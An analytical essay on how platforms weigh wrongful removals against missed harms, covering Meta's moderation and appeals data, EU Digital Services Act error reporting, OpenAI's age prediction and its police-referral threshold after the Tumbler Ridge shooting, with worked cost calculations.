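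The Board's request about Meta's "cross-check" system, which gives some posts extra review before removal, may be more useful. The Board wants Meta to publish the rates at which it wrongly removes content and wrongly leaves it up. It also wants Meta to measure the harm from each error in views, using the views a removed post would have had and the views a missed post did have. Both errors would then be in the same unit, whereas Meta's current figures count false alarms in posts and misses in views. In its progress report for late 2025, Meta wrote that it could now produce key measures of this kind but was still validating them.

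Outside researchers have concentrated on misses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, compared Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the change. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) gives the total as nearly eight million comments. WIRED's *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) has the counts of those that broke Meta's rules:

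| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that CCDH attributed the rise to Meta's decision to cut back proactive enforcement. That is plausible, but the second period also began with a new presidency, when people may have had more to be angry about. The study has no comparison group under the old rules during the same months, so it can't separate the effect of Meta's change from the effect of the news.

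Meta told WIRED that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, and that it couldn't address the findings without seeing the whole study. Meta's claim about prevalence is compatible with the study's findings, because comments about 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Abuse of those politicians could quadruple without noticeably changing the global average.

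In a 2025 survey of users, 66% reported seeing harmful content on Meta's platforms and 77% said they felt less safe expressing themselves, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta declined to comment. Feeling less safe is a harm worth recording, but the survey doesn't measure how many harmful posts Meta missed. Some welcomed the change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, was encouraged that Meta had recognised its automated mistakes, and hoped that the lighter restrictions would apply to everyone and "not just to hot-button U.S. political topics".

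### Where platforms accept more false alarms

Meta kept up its search for child sexual exploitation while it cut back automated enforcement elsewhere. US law requires platforms that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Meta's platforms sent over 1.7 million reports in the first quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the last quarter. Meta (2026) announced in December that it had removed more than 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta would have wrongly removed more than 18,000 accounts.

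Platforms accept such mistakes because a miss can leave a child with an abuser. But false alarms also do more harm in this area. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco whose toddler had a painful swelling in the groin. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the father's phone copied them to Google's servers. Google's software flagged them, and the company closed the father's account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, which held years of email and family photographs.

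A high λ justifies checking an image on slight suspicion, but it doesn't justify closing an account or reporting someone to the police on the same suspicion, because those actions do far more damage when they are wrong. Suppose missing an abuser is 1,000 times as bad as sending a harmless image for a second look. Under the rule, any image with at least a 0.1% chance of being abuse should then get a second look. If falsely accusing a parent is 100 times as bad as a needless second look, the threshold for an accusation is about 9%. The Google case also shows why a second look isn't enough if the reviewer sees only the image, since a photograph taken for a doctor may look the same as one taken by an abuser.

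In mid-2025 many Instagram users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake. In July the BBC reported on three people whom Meta had banned after accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored their accounts after journalists asked about them. More than 100 others contacted the BBC to say Meta had wrongly banned them. Meta acknowledged a technical error that had affected some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem with Facebook or Instagram accounts.

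Meta also disclosed in March 2026 that a bug had briefly more than doubled false alarms late in 2025, and that the Oversight Board would for the first time review the company's approach to disabling accounts. Complaints continued, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes people who lost accounts by mistake and whose appeals often went to AI as well.

Some of Meta's clearest acknowledgements of error involved famous users. On 17 October 2026, it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta blamed its automated systems, saying first that they had reacted to unusually frequent activity and then that they had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. After Brazilian President Lula's campaign complained of restrictions on his accounts, Meta blamed technical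 errors and told the country's electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Few users can get such a fast response, although a 90-minute mistake can matter as much to a small shop on its busiest day.

### What appeals leave out

Outsiders usually learn about false alarms when a user appeals and the platform restores the post. This misses everyone who doesn't appeal, including people who don't think it is worth the trouble and people who don't know the rule well enough to recognise the mistake. Nearly half the respondents in a Meta education programme said they hadn't known the rule they were supposed to have broken. Completing the programme removes a first strike for a minor violation, so a wrongly penalised user can clear the record without a successful appeal. Meta also refuses appeals where there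 are "extreme safety concerns", so there may be the least evidence of error in the most serious cases.

Two hypothetical platforms each receive 100 million posts, 99 million of them harmless. Each removes a million posts and restores 20,000 after appeals. For simplicity, this example assumes that only people with harmless posts appeal.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed | 50,000 | 400,000 |
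| Share of their authors who appeal | 50% | 10% |
| Appeals | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 50% |
| Posts restored | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 5% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05% | 0.40% |

Platform B has eight times as many false alarms but restores the same number of posts, because its reviewers reject half of the appeals from people who are right. Someone who looked at the success rate of appeals might prefer B, since only half of them succeed. A company that moved appeals from careful people to a model with the same faults as its classifier would see fewer successful appeals simply because the model would reject more valid ones.

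Meta reported that appeals and restored posts both fell in early 2025. Fewer mistakes could explain both declines, but so could fewer people choosing to appeal, and fewer removals would lower both counts in any case.

Meta's precision figure avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on complaints. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers relabel a sample of removed content, in some cases with two reviewers per item and a third to settle disagreements. (The page's example mistakenly describes 9,800 to 9,900 of 10,000 removals as "incorrectly identified" at 98% to 99% precision, where it must mean correctly.) The measure covers most but not all enforcement actions. It also counts pieces of content, so it is a poor guide to how often Meta wrongly closes accounts.

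### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish information about these errors. Under Article 15, a platform that uses automated moderation must describe it, its purposes and any safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The platform must also report how many complaints it received and how often it reversed its decisions. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy indicators by the official languages of the member states.

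Article 15 does not define accuracy or error, and the reported error rate depends heavily on the definition. Both platforms in the table could divide restored posts by all removals and report an error rate of 2%. If they instead reviewed a random sample of removals, A would report 5% and B 40%. If they used the share of harmless posts removed, they would report 0.05% and 0.40%. None of these figures includes harmful posts left up, which are also errors.

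A platform also has to decide what counts as a correct removal. In its August 2025 report under the Act for Facebook, Meta (2025) explains that when an authority reports a post, the company first checks it against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them. Meta considers whether the post is unlawful only if it doesn't break those rules, and may then block it in that country alone. A removal can therefore be correct by Meta's rules even though the post was legal, so an error rate that used the law as its standard would be higher.

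Facebook and Instagram count as separate platforms under the Act, and Meta's global reports give a precision figure for each. Between the third quarter of 2025 and mid-2026, Facebook's precision rose from just over 90% to about 91%, and Instagram's from just over 87% to about 92%. Readers can infer from Meta's explanation of its sampling that error means the share of removed items that a second review finds harmless under Meta's rules, but they can't infer the thresholds from it.

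Suppose a classifier makes all the removals and its scores are calibrated, so precision equals the average score of the removed posts. An average of 0.91 could mean that every removed post scored 0.91, or that 80% scored 0.99 and 20% scored 0.59. In the first case the threshold may be as high as 0.91, at which a miss counts as a tenth as bad as a false alarm. In the second it can't be above 0.59, so a miss counts as at least 0.7 times as bad. Instagram's improvement is similarly hard to interpret, because without recall figures outsiders can't tell whether it came from a higher threshold or a better classifier.

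### Whose harmless posts come down

Laboratory tests have found for years that false alarms affect some groups more than others. In 2019 Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the problem was in the labels, since annotators marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when told which dialect a tweet was probably in. Newer models still have difficulty. When Dorn and colleagues tested language models in 2024 on slurs that gender-queer people use about themselves, the models did worst on texts with signs that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets.

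The drag artist's video is an example of the same mistake on a live platform. Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI has particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English. In Brazil, a comment called Lula's opponent a future prisoner, and Meta's automatic translation changed this to future president. The error wasn't a removal, but a moderation system that relied on such a translation would process a statement the user didn't make. Meta blamed technical faults, but Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that its errors differed between the candidates, which they thought undermined that explanation. Meta denies treating anyone unequally.

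These cases make unequal treatment likely, but neither they nor a global average can show how large it is. If 5% of Facebook's removals were in one language and only 55% of those were correct, overall precision would still be 91% if precision across all the other languages was 92.9%. Meta samples several languages to make its global figure representative, so it presumably has some of the data needed to check. The breakdown by language that the Act requires would help with Maltese or Polish, but not with African American English, which would be counted as English.

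Meta's higher thresholds may not help the people most affected by wrongful removals. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless joke between friends a score of 0.6 and a reclaimed slur a score of 0.95. Raising the removal threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the joke up but still removes the slur. There are fewer false alarms in total, but a larger share of them affects the group whose harmless posts get the highest scores.

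## Age prediction and reports to the police

OpenAI makes some decisions about ChatGPT users themselves, as well as about what they write. It predicts whether a user is under 18, and in rare cases it decides whether to report someone to the police. Whether a wrong flag or a missed one does more damage depends largely on what happens after a user is flagged.

In age prediction, a false alarm means treating an adult as a minor, and a miss means treating a minor as an adult. The harm comes from giving a minor the adult version of the product, rather than from a harmful user.

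### When in doubt, under 18

OpenAI decided before its age-prediction system existed that treating a minor as an adult was worse than treating an adult as a minor. Its chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, "If there is doubt, we'll play it safe", meaning that ChatGPT would treat the user as under 18. OpenAI has not published how much doubt is enough. If a 40% chance of being a minor is enough, treating a minor as an adult counts as 1.5 times as bad as the opposite error, and if a 10% chance is enough, it counts as nine times as bad.

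OpenAI began rolling out its age prediction system in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model uses an account's age, the times of day it is active, how it is used and the user's stated age. Users classified as minors see less graphic violence and cannot have sexual or romantic role play, among other limits. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fuller teen version, which also steers students away from homework shortcuts. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor might find this version merely annoying.

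An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account.

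Some adults mistaken for teenagers object more to proving their age than to the restrictions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults minded the extra step less than handing over more personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age. Altman had conceded that asking for ID was a "privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worthwhile. An adult who disagrees can keep using ChatGPT with the teen limits, so a false alarm means losing either some privacy or some access.

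The correction is also less dependable than OpenAI first suggested. In January it promised that wrongly placed adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. On its help page, OpenAI now guarantees this only to adults who were moved out of the adult version by a new prediction, and asks others to check whether their account is eligible. The system can make new predictions about people who have used the adult version for months, which gives it more chances to misclassify them.

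False alarms are also becoming more harmful. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that teenagers will no longer get practical help with weapons or security systems, however innocent their question seems. A locksmith whom the system mistakes for a 16-year-old would lose help with ordinary work. OpenAI should require more evidence than it did in January before it flags someone as a teenager, unless the new limits protect real teenagers enough to make up for this harm.

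### Using the same prediction for adult content

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI said it would give the under-18 version to users whose age it could not confidently confirm, and that adults would have ways to prove their age. With this feature, a miss, in which the system took a minor for an adult, would give the minor sexual material that ChatGPT had previously refused to everyone.

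The Wall Street Journal later reported that the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would have misclassified about 12 million of them, though not all would have looked for erotic chats. OpenAI replied that the system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

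The 12% is a miss rate without a matching false-alarm rate, so it does not show whether OpenAI had a poor detector or a lenient threshold. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October 2026 announcement gave no figure for adults wrongly placed in the teen version. The 12% does show the limits of a rule that applies only when the model is unsure of a user's age, because the model may confidently classify a 15-year-old with an old account and a false date of birth as an adult.

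The same threshold can suit the teen version and fail for adult content, as an example with 1,000 users shows. Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts* says ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January. With 100 million teenagers among them, 125 of the 1,000 would be minors and 875 adults. At the reported rate, the ordinary threshold misses 15 minors. Suppose that it also flags 8% of adults, and that a stricter threshold misses only two minors but flags 40% of adults. A third policy makes no predictions and asks every adult for proof of age. Each adult treated as a minor counts as one unit of harm. A missed minor counts as 10 units if the teen limits merely don't apply, and 200 if the minor gets access to erotic content.

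| | Ordinary threshold | Strict threshold | Proof from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults treated as minors or asked for proof | 70 | 350 | 875 |
| Minors treated as adults | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost, teen limits (λ = 10) | **220** | 370 | 875 |
| Total cost, adult content (λ = 200) | 3,070 | **750** | 875 |

The ordinary threshold is the best of the three for the teen limits. Without any prediction, all 125 minors would go unprotected, at a cost of 1,250. For adult content, the same threshold is much worse than asking everyone for proof. The strict threshold is better than the ordinary one once a miss is more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm, and above about 263 it is better to ask every adult for proof. (The last column assumes that no teenager borrows a parent's passport.)

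OpenAI could use age prediction for the teen limits and require proof of age for erotica. Altman had spoken of offering mature content to users who verified their age, and if everyone had to pass a strict check, the 12% prediction error would not by itself have given any minor access. The news accounts treat that error as a way for minors to get access, so the company may have planned to rely on prediction for at least some users. Requiring proof from everyone would also extend the loss of privacy from wrongly flagged adults to every adult who wanted the feature.

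Misclassification was only one objection. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's council of mental health experts unanimously opposed the plan, and that people inside the company worried about emotional dependence, which can harm adults whose age the system predicts correctly. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026, after two delays. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the company wanted to wait for long-term research. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that in September the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content for everyone.

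Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, failing that, contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. If OpenAI applies this to users it only predicts are minors, officers could go to an adult's home because OpenAI got their age wrong.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. The German broadcaster DW reports that she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself.

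OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Israel National News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that over several days in June 2025 she described scenarios of gun violence, which set off automated alerts. Employees debated whether the posts pointed to a real threat. Some urged the company to tell the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it.

OpenAI could ban the account once it found that the owner had broken its usage policy, but it required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before telling the police. 1News (2026) and other outlets reported that standard after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

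The ban did little to reduce the danger. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed. A ban takes a useful tool away from a harmless person who writes dark fiction, but a dangerous person can open another account, and the company may then lose track of them.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. After the shooting, it also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

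In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago". OpenAI had therefore begun to lower its standard before the attack, although the attack led it to make further promises. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, keeps the words "imminent and credible" but refers to "harm to others" without the words "serious physical". That could be a broader standard or just shorter wording.

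### For and against a lower standard

The old standard had a serious flaw, because it could miss attackers when the company detected them early. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so it was not imminent in any ordinary sense. Police or relatives have more time to help someone who is still only imagining violence. The requirement for a target, a means and a time also depended on people typing their whole plan into a chatbot.

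Police may also know things that OpenAI does not, such as whether someone owns a gun or has threatened a neighbour. A conversation that means little on its own could matter a great deal to officers who have that information. Officers can also look into a report and close it, so reporting someone is not the same as accusing them.

In 2025, Altman made much of the case against a lower standard when he argued that conversations with AI deserve the same kind of protection as conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. He allowed exceptions for threats to life, but each added exception makes that protection less reliable. If users think that describing a violent thought may get them reported to the police, those who most need to talk about such thoughts may stop, and ChatGPT could no longer calm them down or direct them to help. The comparison with doctors also supports some reporting, since California's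 Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to protect the intended victim. However, OpenAI's reviewers have only an account and its messages to judge from, whereas a therapist usually knows the patient.

OpenAI has also warned that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. This account of the warning comes from a critic, the law firm Edelson, in its statement *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Distress is the right thing to count if thousands of harmless people would experience it, even though it sounds trivial next to eight deaths. A police visit could also be dangerous for some of those people.

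Referrals also raise a problem of fair process. OpenAI lets people appeal bans, but its April statement describes no way to contest a referral to the police. Once OpenAI makes a referral, the police have the conversation and the company can't take it back.

A Brazilian case shows how much a report can harm the person it concerns. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a 36-year-old farmer whom the authorities accused of spending two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life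 if the accusation is true, but it led to an innocent man's detention if it is false.

### Hundreds of millions of users

O'Leary's letter gives the number of ChatGPT users as "hundreds of millions". At that scale, even a tiny false-alarm rate produces many reports. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million users, 100 of them are planning an attack, and OpenAI would report 90 of those 100.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right | Harmless people per attacker reported |
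|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800,000 | 0.01% | 8,889 |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 0.1% | 889 |
| 0.001% | 8,000 | 1.1% | 89 |
| 0.0001% | 800 | 10% | 9 |

These rates apply to the whole process, including human review. If the automated systems flagged 0.1% of harmless users and reviewers cleared 99% of those, the 0.001% row would apply. The yearly total also depends on the period each rate covers. If the system checked everyone weekly and made 8,000 new mistakes each time, it would report 416,000 harmless people in a year.

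The table does not rule out a lower standard. Most people would consider a mass killing more than 89 times as bad as a needless police visit, so the 0.001% row looks worthwhile under the cost formula. The workload would not be overwhelming, since 8,000 reports worldwide, at ten hours each, would occupy about 40 officers for a year.

The weak point is the assumption that each report of a future attacker prevents the attack. Officers may visit, find nothing illegal and leave. If one in 20 reports of real attackers prevented an attack, a miss would have to be about 1,780 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the same row. The harm from a false alarm also ranges from an awkward conversation to weeks in a cell. A company that reports users in many countries needs some idea of how the police in each will behave.

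The only published count is far below most of these figures. OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would make about 800 a year, or one for every million weekly users. Even if every referral were a mistake, the yearly false-alarm rate would be about 0.0001%. Harmless users as a group therefore face a very small risk at present, though the low rate does not lessen the harm to anyone reported by mistake.

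We can tell almost nothing from the count about how many reports were right. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and no number of arrests or charges. The company did write that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news stories about the Brazilian case and a cyberstalking case in Florida. If the dates in the Brazilian story are right, the arrest was around 20 June, so that referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

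### How one miss can move a threshold

After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had to explain itself to Canadian ministers. Altman apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". In September 2026, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the claims are untested and that no court has ever applied the duty to warn, which is central to them, to an AI company. The province has also asked for a change in the criminal law to make AI companies accountable, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

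False alarms rarely lead to anything comparable. They affect unconnected people in different countries, who may be ashamed or may never learn that the police came because of a chatbot conversation. When newspapers do report a false alarm, little may change. Google kept the San Francisco father's account closed even after the police had cleared him.

This difference can distort a threshold even if everyone is careful. Suppose a company hears about only 1% of its false alarms but 90% of its misses, because reporters publish attackers' names and employees then look up the accounts. If it minimises the harm it hears about, it will overweight misses relative to false alarms by a factor of 90. A company that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm would act as though it were 90,000 times as bad, and would report people when the probability of an attack was about 0.001% instead of 0.1%.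 Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 bypass followed a similar pattern, since one well-publicised miss led to a classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests.

A visible miss can still be good evidence. The Tumbler Ridge shooting showed that OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders had failed, and that someone who didn't meet the old criteria could carry out an attack. The earlier threshold may have been too high because a company doesn't learn of its misses until someone acts. But the shooting gave little new information about how bad a mass killing is. If OpenAI had already weighed that harm properly, the attack was a reason to change its estimate of the risk, not the weight it gave a miss relative to a false alarm.

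How far to change that estimate depends on how many similar accounts led to nothing. If reviewers had seen 100 accounts like this one and one owner became a killer, the risk per account would be around 1%. If they had seen 100,000, it would be around 0.001%. A company that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful report should report them all only if there were no more than about 1,000 such accounts. OpenAI has not published the number. It says it would now report this account, but that shows only that the new criteria catch a case it already knew about, not how many harmless people also meet them.

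Outsiders can't judge the original decision from the conversations either. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports the attorney general's complaint that OpenAI would not give the conversations to the province. OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

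A ruling for the province would make it expensive for AI companies not to report people to the police. Unless wrongful reports became expensive too, companies would have a reason to report more people than they think is justified, given the harms of missed and wrongful reports.

OpenAI has also added milder responses. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A wrongly ended chat does far less harm than a wrongful police report, so these measures can have much lower thresholds. The company has also restricted details of past mass attacks for all users. It therefore doesn't have to guess who is dangerous, but the restriction produces a false alarm whenever it blocks a historian or journalist who needs those details.

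OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing error rates. Even with full access to police records, OpenAI would struggle to count false alarms exactly, because the record can look the same for a harmless person as for a would-be attacker who was deterred by a police visit.
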